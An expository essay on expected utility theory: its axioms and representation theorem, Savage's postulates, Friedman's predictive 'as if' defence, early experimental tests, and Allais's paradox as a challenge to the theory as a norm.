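# Allais, Ellsberg and the split between normative and descriptive expected utility theory

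## Expected utility theory, its axioms and the kinds of claim made for it

Expected utility theory ranks options with uncertain outcomes by the sum of the utilities of those outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have used it as their main model of decisions about insurance, investment and gambling. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which he thought sensible people would violate the theory. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, did the same with bets on coloured balls drawn from urns. Many defenders of the theory replied that a rational person ought to follow it, whatever people in fact do. How good that reply is depends on the assumptions behind the formula and on the kind of claim its defenders use it to make.

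### Outcomes, lotteries and the formula

An outcome is anything that may result from a choice: a sum of money, a holiday, a recovery from illness. A lottery is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities, and a sure gain counts as a lottery with probability 1 on a single outcome. A utility function gives each outcome x a number u(x). If lottery p yields the outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

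EU(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and under the theory p ranks at least as high as another lottery q exactly when EU(p) is at least as large as EU(q).

Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, gives the example of a draw with 10,000 tickets. The winner gets a holiday in Greece and the price of the ticket back, and everyone else loses five euros. Suppose that, for some person, the holiday has a utility of 60,000, losing five euros has a utility of −7, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. The ticket's expected utility is then 60,000 × 0.0001 − 7 × 0.9999, or about −1, so this person should not buy it.

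The earliest writers on games of chance valued a game by its average payoff in money. Christiaan Huygens, in 1657, priced a game with equal chances of three and seven shillings at five shillings. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer described a game that raised a problem for this method, simplifying one by Nicolaus Bernoulli. A coin decides the prize: one écu if tails first comes up on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds half an écu to the average, so the average is infinite, yet nobody of good sense would pay a fortune to play. Cramer proposed valuing money by the use one can make of it. If the value of a sum grows with its square root, the game is worth a little under three écus. Daniel Bernoulli built the general theory on the same idea in 1738. Moscati points out that these writers wanted to say what sensible people should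 pay and tested their answers against what merchants and skilled players did, so the subject mixed the normative and the descriptive from the start.

### The axioms for known probabilities

By the early 1940s few economists still supported the theory. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, revived it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and in the 1947 edition they added a proof that gave the theory a new basis. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries, assumed that those preferences met certain conditions, and derived the utilities from them.

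Around 1950 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage worked at the University of Chicago, where the Cowles Commission, an institute for mathematical economics, employed Jacob Marschak. Paul Samuelson taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Allais taught in Paris. In California, Norman Dalkey, Kenneth Arrow and others argued about the new axioms at the RAND Corporation, a think tank set up to do research for the US Air Force.

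Several versions of the axioms circulated. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, uses the one that Friedman and Savage published in 1952, which has three conditions:

- Weak order. The agent can compare any two lotteries (one is better, or they are equally good), and the comparisons are transitive: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse. No outcome is so splendid or so terrible that its probability ceases to matter.
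- Independence. Take any third lottery r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1. The agent finds p at least as good as q if and only if she finds "p with probability α, otherwise r" at least as good as "q with probability α, otherwise r".

Expected utility theory depends most on the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers a sure 100 euros to an even chance of 250. She is then offered a coin toss that gives her whichever of these options she picks on heads and a book token on tails. By independence, she should still pick the 100 euros. The usual reason is that heads and tails exclude each other. A right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable because they are worn together, but she can never receive both the 100 euros and the book token, so the token cannot make the 100 euros more or less attractive.

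The theory also relies on a fourth, unlisted assumption, that agents treat a lottery played in stages as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. If the woman in the example picks the even chance of 250 euros, she faces a coin toss followed by another gamble. Under this assumption, that is the same as a single lottery with a half chance of the token, a quarter chance of 250 euros and a quarter chance of nothing. Mongin calls the assumption the principle of compound lotteries, though it is more commonly known as the reduction of compound lotteries to simple ones. He notes that agents may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same. Anyone who attributes a violation of the formula to a failure of independence therefore has to assume that the violator accepts the reduction.

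Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms, which confused readers for some years. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries, where later writers mixed single lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if swapping a lottery in a mixture for an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good, which is a form of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to the way the mass of two joined objects stays the same if one replaces either with another of equal mass. Experience firmly establishes this for mass, but Fishburn and Wakker remark that the corresponding condition for preferences has no such standing and that later experiments have gone against it. Dalkey worked out in 1949 how the implicit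 assumption entered, and in 1950 Marschak and the mathematician John Nash were the first to publish independence as an explicit condition.

### What the representation theorem proves

According to the representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy weak order, continuity and independence if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

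Three outcomes are enough to illustrate the proof: 500 euros, 100 euros and nothing. Set u(500) = 1 and u(0) = 0. By continuity, there is some chance of 500 euros (with nothing otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure 100 euros. Suppose it is 0.4, and set u(100) = 0.4. If she is offered a half chance of 100 euros, independence lets her replace the 100 euros with the equally good gamble, and by the reduction of compound lotteries the result is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of 500 euros. Every lottery can be converted in this way into an equally good chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. The agent prefers the larger chance, so she would take the half chance of 100 euros over, say, a 0.15 chance of 500 euros.

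In this construction, utility is defined last and represents preferences the agent already has. Marschak's *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) defines it as the quantity whose mathematical expectation "the rational man" maximizes if he obeys the postulates. Saying that she chose the 100 euros because they had more expected utility therefore explains nothing. Similarly, u(100) = 0.4 does not mean that 100 euros give her two fifths of the satisfaction of 500. Savage warned readers against confusing the new function with the older notion of utility in choices without risk, as Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002).

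The theorem also leaves open how the agent makes her choices. She might assign each outcome x the number 2 raised to the power u(x) and rank lotteries by the probability-weighted geometric mean of those numbers. Her choices would always match those of an expected utility maximizer, though she never computes an expected utility. Someone who chooses by feel could also satisfy the axioms.

The theorem shows that the expected utility formula fits a person's preferences if they satisfy the axioms, but it gives her no reason to have such preferences. If she rejects independence, it follows only that the formula does not fit her preferences. Critics of the theory can also use the theorem, because a single set of choices that violates an axiom rules out every utility function at once, however much the chooser values money.

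### Risk, uncertainty and Savage's framework

Everything so far assumes that the probabilities are given. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind one cannot. He wanted the distinction to explain why profits persist when competition ought to eliminate them. Decision theorists now use the words a little more simply. A ticket holder who knows that there are 10,000 tickets decides under risk, while a patient who wonders whether an operation will go well, with no agreed odds to consult, decides under uncertainty.

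Savage extended expected utility to the patient's kind of problem. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) starts with states of the world, consequences and acts, but no probabilities. A state is a complete description of whatever the person is uncertain about, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must do something about a sixth, which may be rotten.

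| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

In principle the table could cover a whole life, because Savage treats a chain of decisions as the choice of one policy at the outset. He concedes that nobody could plan a life, or even a picnic, this way. In practice people apply the scheme to small, isolated problems, and he admits that he cannot formulate rules for isolating them. A person who accepts all his postulates therefore still needs judgment to decide what goes into the table.

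Savage infers a person's probabilities from the bets she would make. In his example, she is holding a brown egg and a white egg. An observer offers her a dollar if she correctly names one of them as good, and promises to replace both with fresh eggs whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If she names the brown egg, then it is more probable to her that the brown one is good. Savage prefers this to asking her, since what she reports about her state of mind might have nothing to do with how she acts. He assumes that she would make the same guess for a penny as for a dollar if she took the same care over it. This is one of seven postulates, which together imply that she ranks acts as though she were maximizing expected utility, with a utility function and a single set of personal probabilities. Two reasonable people may have different probabilities for the same event.

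Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty then makes no difference to the choices of a person who obeys the postulates. She treats the operation as she would treat a lottery with some particular odds. Ellsberg later asked, under the name of ambiguity, whether she may rationally treat it differently because she has little information.

Some of the postulates are hard to read as rules of conduct. The sixth is, roughly, that one can divide the world into pieces so small that changing an act's consequence on any one of them never overturns a strict preference. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* objects that it would be bizarre to say the world ought to be like that, and concludes that any proof relying on the sixth postulate cannot justify the theory as a norm. This argument seems to me too quick as it stands, because one can imagine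 adding a coin to the world and tossing it as many times as the division requires.

Without such an addition, a person who faces only a few states may obey the other postulates and still have preferences that fit several sets of probabilities, or none.

### The sure-thing principle and how it differs from independence

Savage introduces his best-known postulate with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily, apart from the assumption that preferences form an order.

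The formal version, his second postulate, concerns acts that have the same outcomes in some states of the world. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a race between three horses. Bet f pays 3 dollars if the first horse wins, 0 if the second does and 7 if the third does; bet g pays 3, 1 and 5. Both pay the same if the first horse wins, so a preference for f over g has to depend on what they pay if one of the other two wins. If the bookmaker raises the common payment from 3 to 4 in both bets, the preference should not change.

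The sure-thing principle resembles independence, and writers in the 1950s often conflated the two, but they apply to different objects. Independence concerns lotteries mixed in stated proportions, so it does not apply to bets on a race without stated odds. The sure-thing principle concerns acts and states, and a person can obey it without maximizing expected utility. Suppose each of three horses has a known one-in-three chance of winning, and a gambler values money at its face value if the first horse wins but at its square root if another does. She ranks bets by adding up the three values. If two bets pay the same when a given horse wins, that payment cancels out of the comparison, so she obeys the sure-thing principle. Yet she values a bet paying 100 dollars on the first horse at 100 and the same bet on the second at 10, although both are the same lottery, a one-third chance of 100 dollars.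 Because she values the same lottery differently depending on the horse, her preferences are not preferences over lotteries, and independence does not apply to them.

Fishburn and Wakker show that Savage's sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent if the agent cares only about the lottery that a bet generates and events can be divided as finely as one likes. The proof is less simple than people once thought. Mongin finds that participants in a May 1952 Paris conference on risk, where Savage presented a draft of his theory, often overlooked the difference between the two conditions. Allais aimed his paradox at the sure-thing principle, although his example used stated probabilities and the condition it violated was independence.

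### Description, prediction and norm

The expected utility formula can be used to make three different claims. A descriptive claim is that people's choices in fact fit the formula. An "as if" claim is that supposing people do the calculation predicts their behaviour well, whether or not anyone does it. A normative claim is that a rational person ought to choose this way. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, still called expected utility the predominant descriptive and normative model of choice under uncertainty in economics.

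Savage separated two of these readings in 1954. He wrote that his postulates can serve as a prediction of how people or animals behave, and that as a prediction they are a "crude and shallow" theory, useful within limits. He mainly wanted them as a norm, to "police my own decisions for consistency". His model was logic, since people often make logical mistakes and nobody takes those mistakes as evidence against logic.

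Someone who prefers f to g, g to h, and h to f is a counterexample to the descriptive claim, since no utility function fits her preferences. An economist who makes only the "as if" claim can disregard her as long as the formula keeps predicting well in the markets he studies. The normative claim implies that she should revise her preferences. Savage reports that when he notices three such preferences of his own, he feels much as he does when he finds a contradiction among his beliefs, and that he has no trouble reversing one of them.

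The comparison with logic is open to dispute. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, proposes a more modest reading, in which an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the problem at hand to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is good for some problems, but for others a different argument is better. On this view, a person who departs from the formula has not necessarily made a mistake.

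If Moscati's ticket buyer agrees that the ticket is not a sensible purchase but buys it anyway, his choice counts against expected utility theory as a description of behaviour, but not as a norm. Someone who understands the postulates, breaks one and does not regret it is a harder case. Savage imagined a man who makes no mistakes in logic but thinks it more sensible to follow his own taste than a theory somebody else made up. Savage did not see how he could really refute this man. He could only compare his own introspection with the man's, because he justified the postulates by saying that a person who considers them carefully wants to obey them.

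## Expected utility as a predictor: the "as if" defence

Savage could not refute someone who trusts his own taste over the postulates, but an economist who only wants to predict how people insure and gamble does not need to. Savage had worked on such predictions himself in two papers with Milton Friedman, published in 1948 and 1952. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, points out that both papers treat expected utility as an empirical hypothesis and offer rough tests of it. In 1953 Friedman published a general defence of this way of doing economics.

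### A utility curve that bends twice

The 1948 paper *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* tries to reconcile expected utility maximization with the fact that people gamble. Economists commonly believed that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. If so, a person who maximizes expected utility will never accept a fair gamble, because the dollars she may win are worth less to her than the dollars she may lose. The English economist Alfred Marshall concluded that utility maximization does not explain choices involving risk. Friedman and Savage kept the maximization and dropped the assumption that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

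Friedman and Savage wanted a utility curve that would fit some familiar facts. Many people on low incomes buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and lotteries usually offer several prizes instead of one enormous one. Their proposed curve flattens as wealth rises from a low level, steepens in the middle, and flattens again at the top. The numbers below are invented to match this shape.

| Wealth in dollars | Utility |
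|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 |
| 49,500 | 99.5 |
| 49,900 | 99.9 |
| 50,000 | 100 |
| 129,900 | 300 |
| 209,900 | 360 |

A homeowner has 50,000 dollars, of which she would lose 40,000 if her house burned down. The chance of a fire is 1 in 100, so her average loss is 400 dollars, and an insurer charges 500 for full cover. Suppose her utility is 100 if she has 50,000 dollars, 99.5 if she has 49,500 and 20 if she has 10,000. Her expected utility is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 = 99.2 without insurance and 99.5 with it, so the theory predicts that she will buy the insurance.

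She can also spend 100 dollars on a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 80,000 dollars, which is worth only 80 dollars on average. Buying it gives her an expected utility of 0.999 × 99.9 + 0.001 × 300, or about 100.10, against 100 if she keeps her money, so she buys the ticket too. A 1 in 2,000 chance of 160,000 dollars at the same price would give her only about 100.03. The second bend in the curve therefore gives organizers a reason to split the prize money into smaller prizes.

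Friedman and Savage chose this shape because it fitted facts they already had, so its fit with those facts is weak evidence for the theory. The curve also implies things that seem false. Suppose the homeowner's neighbour has 90,000 dollars, where the curve is steepening, and a utility of 170. She would stake 40,000 dollars on a fair coin toss, since an even chance of 50,000 and 130,000 dollars gives her an expected utility of about 200. Comfortable families rarely make such bets. The economist Harry Markowitz raised objections of this sort in 1952 and proposed that the positions of the bends depend on the wealth a person is used to.

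According to the blog post *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), Samuelson, who was still sceptical of expected utility, thought it ridiculous to deduce the shape of the utility curve from purchases of insurance and lottery tickets. One reason to doubt the deduction is that people may enjoy the lottery itself. The formula counts only the payoffs, so an economist who applies it to such a person will mistake her enjoyment for a bend in her utility of money.

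### The billiard player and the argument from prediction

Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance, and that few people know the odds or could do the sums. They replied that the objection was "not strictly relevant", because they were making only an "as if" claim about a particular class of decisions. The test was whether the claim predicted those decisions accurately enough. It did not matter whether people knew the odds, what they said they were doing, or what psychologists could find out about it.

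Friedman and Savage (1948) compared the chooser to an expert billiard player. One can predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best direction of travel, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates almost instantly, though nobody thinks he does any of this. Friedman (1953) used the example again in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* and explained that the prediction works because a player who could not somehow reach much the same results as the formulas would not be an expert.

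Friedman took the distinction between positive (descriptive) and normative economics from the economist John Neville Keynes, and his essay is about the positive kind. He had in mind critics who complained that economics assumes man to be "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". In *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, Jallais, Pradier and Teira cite him as the leading figure among those who thought predictive success alone justified expected utility models.

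1. Economists should judge a theory only by how well it predicts the things it is meant to predict.
2. Expected utility theory predicts well how people choose among risks in economic life.
3. So it is no objection to the theory that people do not calculate expected utilities.

### Judging a theory only by its predictions

The "as if" defence is reasonable in holding that false assumptions alone do not discredit a model, since every model leaves things out. But economists often have to predict choices that nobody has observed yet, such as the demand for a new type of insurance, and then they have no record of success to go by. Suppose homeowners really follow a rule of thumb, such as "insure whatever you could not afford to replace", that happens to match the expected utility formula for houses. An economist who knows the rule can work out where the match will fail, but one who knows only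 that the formula has worked for houses cannot.

Friedman and Savage themselves found it hard to judge expected utility by its predictions, because there was so little direct evidence about insurance and gambling. In 1952 they turned to what they called indirect evidence. They argued that the axioms call to mind many implications that anyone can check by casual observation, and that nothing had contradicted these so far. They added that a reader who considers the independence axiom will find that he would not deliberately violate it, which is some reason to think that people tend to avoid flagrant violations.

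Starmer finds both arguments unconvincing. Most of the axioms concern consistency across several choices, and in everyday life an observer rarely sees the same person make all the choices needed to test them. The second argument fails because people can accept a principle without acting on it. Friedman and Savage need the further claim that people rarely break principles they accept, and the evidence is against it.

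Starmer's clearest counterexample is a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the group that read this description, 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain one, under which 400 people would die. Few people would argue that the wording should determine the choice, but it did for many participants.

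Economists have not always judged theories by their predictions. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, which gives each outcome a decision weight in place of its probability. In its simplest form, the theory implies that people will sometimes choose an option that is plainly worse than another. Fishburn, Machina and Quiggin all treated this as a serious defect. Kahneman and Tversky supposed that people first discard such options when they notice them, but the theory then implies that some people's preferences will be circular, which Quiggin called an "undesirable result". Starmer objects that these criticisms do not rest on evidence about what people choose. In 1999 he reported an experiment that tested for circular preferences and found them.

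### The Mosteller–Nogee experiment

Testing the second premise required data, and for several years the main data came from a dice game at Harvard. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, traces the game to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where the statistician Frederick Mosteller worked with Friedman and Savage during the war. The 1948 paper suggested testing the theory by measuring someone's utilities and then using them to predict further choices. Suppose a woman is offered gambles that pay 500 dollars if she loses. If she finds 600 dollars as good as a 0.6 chance of 1,000, and 1,000 dollars as good as a 0.2 chance of 10,000, then she should find 600 dollars as good as a 0.12 chance of 10,000. If she does not, she is not maximizing expected utility.

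Mosteller discussed the design with both men by letter from February 1948. He ran the experiment from February to May 1949 with Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, and they published it in 1951. Their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, each of whom received a dollar to play with at the start of every session.

In the first part, the experimenters showed a subject a poker hand made of five dice, such as 66431, and told him the odds of beating it. If he chose to play, he rolled five dice, won a stated sum if he beat the hand, and lost five cents if he did not. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and the chances of winning ranged from about two in three to about one in a hundred.

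Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds of each hand fixed and varied the prize, because they thought people understood money better than probabilities. They counted a subject as indifferent at the prize for which he accepted the bet half the time. This method allowed for the possibility that a subject might accept a bet on one occasion and decline the same bet on another, which the axioms rule out. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had used a similar method in the 1920s to measure how people compare sensations such as the brightness of lights.

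To turn these results into utilities, they assigned a utility of 0 to no change in money and −1 to a loss of five cents. Suppose a subject has one chance in three of beating a hand and is indifferent between betting and not betting when the prize is 12 cents. Then ⅓ × u(12 cents) − ⅔ × 1 = 0, so 12 cents has a utility of 2. Repeating this for seven hands gave seven points on the subject's utility curve.

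In the second part, the experimenters used these curves to predict the subject's choices in a more complicated game. He now faced two hands at once. He won one prize for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both, and otherwise lost his five cents.

Mosteller and Nogee obtained utility curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. Most of the students' curves flattened as the sums grew, so the students tended to avoid risk, while most of the guardsmen's curves steepened. The predictions for the second game were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". Mosteller and Nogee concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that people maximize expected utility.

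This is modest support for a theory that economists would apply to house insurance and investment. Fifteen people played for small change, and critics including Allais and Ellsberg said the results were inconclusive or would not carry over to realistic decisions. The measured curves are also hard to square with Friedman and Savage's theory. Their utility curve covers a person's whole wealth, and any such curve is practically straight over a few cents. Their theory therefore predicts that the students and guardsmen would be nearly neutral towards risk at these stakes. Friedman and Savage nevertheless claimed in 1952 that the experiment justified "mild optimism".

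Moscati points out that the design assumed subjects took the stated chances at face value. Around the same time, the psychologists Malcolm Preston, Philip Baratta and Richard Griffith found signs that bettors treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. If that is right, the experimenters had one equation with two unknowns, the utility of the prize and the chance as the subject perceived it. A subject who treats one chance in a hundred as two in a hundred, and is indifferent at some prize, gives that prize a utility of 49, but Mosteller and Nogee would have recorded 99. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, pressed this objection in 1953.

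In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to remove this difficulty in a new experiment with nineteen Stanford students, and they too concluded in favour of expected utility. When Davidson and Suppes repeated the experiment in 1955 with seven music students and classical records as prizes, so many of the students' preferences were cyclical that the researchers could hardly rank the records, let alone measure their utility. Moscati thinks the records were probably too alike for the students to tell which they preferred.

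### Whether competition removes those who break the axioms

Friedman had another reason to expect firms, at least, to behave as if they maximized returns. An owner may decide by habit or by chance. If his decisions happen to come close to those that maximize returns, his firm will prosper and have the money to expand. If they do not, it will lose money and eventually close. The firms an economist observes will therefore mostly be those that act as if they maximized returns, however their owners decide.

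The argument was about profits, and it does not carry over easily to expected utility. Suppose that each year a firm can invest any share of its capital in a venture that either multiplies the investment by 2.5 or loses all of it, with equal chances. A firm that maximises expected money will invest everything every year, because each dollar invested returns 1.25 dollars on average. Although this firm obeys every axiom of expected utility, its chance of surviving ten years is 1 in 1,024. A rival that invests a tenth of its capital each year out of habit will still have a third of its capital even if it loses ten times in a row. Competition favours some attitudes to risk over others, and the axioms do not rule out attitudes that are likely to ruin a firm.

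It is also unclear what would remove households from the market. Someone who buys too many lottery tickets has less money to spend, but she stays in the market and keeps buying them. *A Tale of Two Classics* likens Friedman's reasoning to the "naive adaptationism" that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized, in which a biologist assumes, without showing it, that natural selection must have produced a trait.

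Markets may still teach people something, and Starmer describes the best evidence for this. When experimenters ask people how much they would pay for an object and how much they would accept to give it up, the second sum is usually much larger, though according to standard theory the two should be close. The gap tends to shrink when people trade repeatedly in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so that nobody gains by misstating what the object is worth to her. Starmer thinks the subjects may be learning from the trades they miss. He adds that this could support expected utility theory only if markets corrected violations of it in the same way, which nobody had shown.

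### A prediction gives no reason to obey

Even if all of Friedman's claims were true, they would give nobody a reason to follow the axioms. A beginner at billiards has a reason to copy the expert because both want to sink the ball, and anyone can see whether they do. A person choosing between lotteries has no such goal separate from her preferences, and her utilities only represent the preferences she already has. If she prefers an option that the formula ranks lower, the economist's prediction is wrong, but she has not fallen short of any goal.

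An older argument does go from facts about how people choose to advice. Daniel Bernoulli recommended his formula on the ground that experienced merchants already followed it. In 1784 the Marquis de Condorcet replied that a sensible merchant instead wants to be almost certain of keeping enough to feed his family, and to have a fairly high chance of recovering his investment with interest and a return for his work. Jallais and colleagues see two weaknesses in any argument that bases advice on what experts do. Deciding who counts as an expert is already a normative question, and one has to show that the experts succeeded because of their rule and were not just lucky.

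The predictive defence is also vulnerable to evidence in a way that the normative claim is not. The formula can still predict well when many people make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are random. If some homeowners pay too much for insurance and about as many pay too little, an economist who uses the formula may still get the total right, but he will get it wrong if most of them err in the same direction. The Allais pattern is a systematic departure of this kind. An economist who defends the formula as a predictor cannot dismiss the people who show the pattern as irrational, because he set out to predict what people do, rational or not. Savage could call his own lapse a mistake only because by then he was defending expected utility as a norm.

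### Markets, single choices and rival "as if" models

Friedman's best reply is that he never promised to predict every choice. He and Savage wrote about a particular class of decisions and asked for predictions accurate enough for the purpose at hand. An economist who wants to know whether higher premiums will reduce the demand for insurance may do well enough with a formula that fails on carefully constructed pairs of lotteries. According to the research review *Risk and choice*, expected utility is still the most widely used theory of risk and uncertainty, especially in fields outside pure decision theory such as macroeconomics, public economics and game theory.

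Wide use may only mean that the formula is simple to work with. The reply needs evidence that the formula predicts well in those fields, and that its failures in single choices do not accumulate over many choices. Some of them probably do. If most people treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood as larger than it is, they will be willing to pay more for flood insurance, and the whole market will differ from what the formula predicts at the true odds. In *Risky Curves* (2011), the economists Daniel Friedman and Shyam Sunder go further, arguing that some sixty years of searching have not produced a utility curve that is useful for predicting choices other than those used to estimate it. If they are right, the formula fails by Milton Friedman's own standard.

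Many critics have concluded that economists should model how people actually decide. Prospect theory seems to do this, with its decision weights and its separate treatment of gains and losses. Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer objected in 2010 that such theories are "as if" models too, because they add terms to the formula that nobody calculates either. Gigerenzer and others had proposed that people use simple rules. In one, the priority heuristic, a person choosing between two gambles compares the worst outcomes first, then the chances of the worst outcomes, then the best outcomes, and stops at the first difference that is large enough.

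In *Behavioural and Heuristic Models Are As-If Models Too – And That's Ok*, Moscati extends the objection to the simple rules. He argues that the processes described by behavioural models, including heuristics, are too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. He concludes that economists should read all these models as "as if" models, and that doing so is acceptable. If he is right, the fact that nobody calculates expected utilities is no reason to prefer prospect theory, and economists should compare the two theories on their predictions, including those about the choices Allais devised.

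## Allais's argument that rational people may violate expected utility

Allais devised his choice problems in 1952 to challenge expected utility as a norm. He wanted to show that a careful person who understands probability may violate it for good reasons.

### The two choices

The amounts are in millions of French francs, and 100 million was a fortune. A person chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

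| Option | Chance of 500 million | Chance of 100 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Allais expected a very prudent person to choose A and D. A makes her rich for certain, whereas B leaves a 1 percent chance of winning nothing. With C or D she will most likely win nothing anyway, so she may be willing to give up one chance in a hundred of winning for a prize five times as large.

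No utility function fits this pair of choices. If she prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0),

and adding 0.89 u(0) to both sides gives

0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is the expected utility of D. A person who maximizes expected utility and prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

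If we set u(0) = 0, someone who takes A over B must assign 100 million a utility greater than ten elevenths that of 500 million, and someone who takes D over C must assign it a utility less than ten elevenths that of 500 million. No utility curve can satisfy both conditions, so the extra bend that Friedman and Savage put into the curve does not resolve the conflict.

The theory allows two other pairs of choices. Someone who cares only about the average payoff will choose B (139 million against 100) and D (50 million against 11). Someone who gains little from any money beyond the first 100 million will choose A and C. The remaining pair, B and C, also violates the theory, but Mongin notes that most people who violate it in Allais's example choose A and D.

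### Why independence is the axiom that fails

The algebra shows that the formula as a whole does not fit, but it does not show which axiom is responsible. To find out, take a lottery L that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. The four options then look like this:

- A is an 11 percent chance of 100 million, and otherwise 100 million.
- B is an 11 percent chance of playing L, and otherwise 100 million.
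- C is an 11 percent chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D is an 11 percent chance of playing L, and otherwise nothing.

An 11 percent chance of playing L gives a 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 chance of 500 million, as in the original options. A and B differ only in whether the 11 percent chance leads to 100 million or to L, and so do C and D. Under the independence axiom, what happens the other 89 percent of the time cannot affect the preference. Someone who prefers 100 million to L should therefore choose A and C, and someone who prefers L should choose B and D. A person who chooses A and D prefers 100 million to L when the other 89 percent leads to 100 million, but prefers L when it leads to nothing.

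This restatement relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, so a person who chooses A and D may be rejecting that principle rather than independence. Mongin reports that most decision theorists have still followed Allais in blaming independence. He suspects that the most influential reason is practical, since keeping the reduction makes it easier to build the mathematics of a rival theory. Allais himself said only that some people who choose A and D are familiar with the probability calculus, which suggests that they would accept the reduction.

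### The common ratio example

Allais's 1953 article contains a second counterexample, aimed at an axiom of Samuelson's that is close to independence. Its structure was complicated, and decision theorists now study a simpler version called the common ratio effect. In this version, reducing the chances of winning in one pair of options by the same proportion produces the other pair.

Suppose a person can have 50 dollars for certain or an even chance of 120 dollars, and she takes the 50. She then chooses between a 2 percent chance of 50 dollars and a 1 percent chance of 120, a choice analysed in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, and this time she goes for the 120. With u(0) = 0, taking the sure 50 dollars implies

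u(50) > 0.5 u(120),

while preferring the 1 percent chance of 120 dollars implies

0.02 u(50) < 0.01 u(120), and hence u(50) < 0.5 u(120).

She again violates the independence axiom. A 2 percent chance of 50 dollars is equivalent to a 2 percent chance of getting the option she preferred in the original choice, and a 1 percent chance of 120 dollars is equivalent to a 2 percent chance of getting the option she turned down. In both cases, she gets nothing the other 98 percent of the time.

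Experimenters have found this pattern more often than the choice of A and D. However, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) re-examined 143 experimental designs in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* and found that the pattern's frequency varies a good deal with the design.

### The four steps of the 1953 article

In *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953), Allais gives the example of choosing A and D near the end of an argument about rationality. Textbooks, however, usually present this choice as an experimental finding that refuted expected utility theory. Mongin reconstructs the argument in four steps and is surprised that later decision theorists paid so little attention to its structure.

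Allais started from the claim that expected utility theory does not describe "the real man", and that everyone now agreed on this, including the Americans who defended the theory. He exaggerated slightly, since Friedman did not agree, but most of the theory's supporters at the Paris conference had not tried to defend it as a description. Allais therefore probably did not offer his example as an empirical refutation, since he thought nobody still believed the theory was descriptively accurate.

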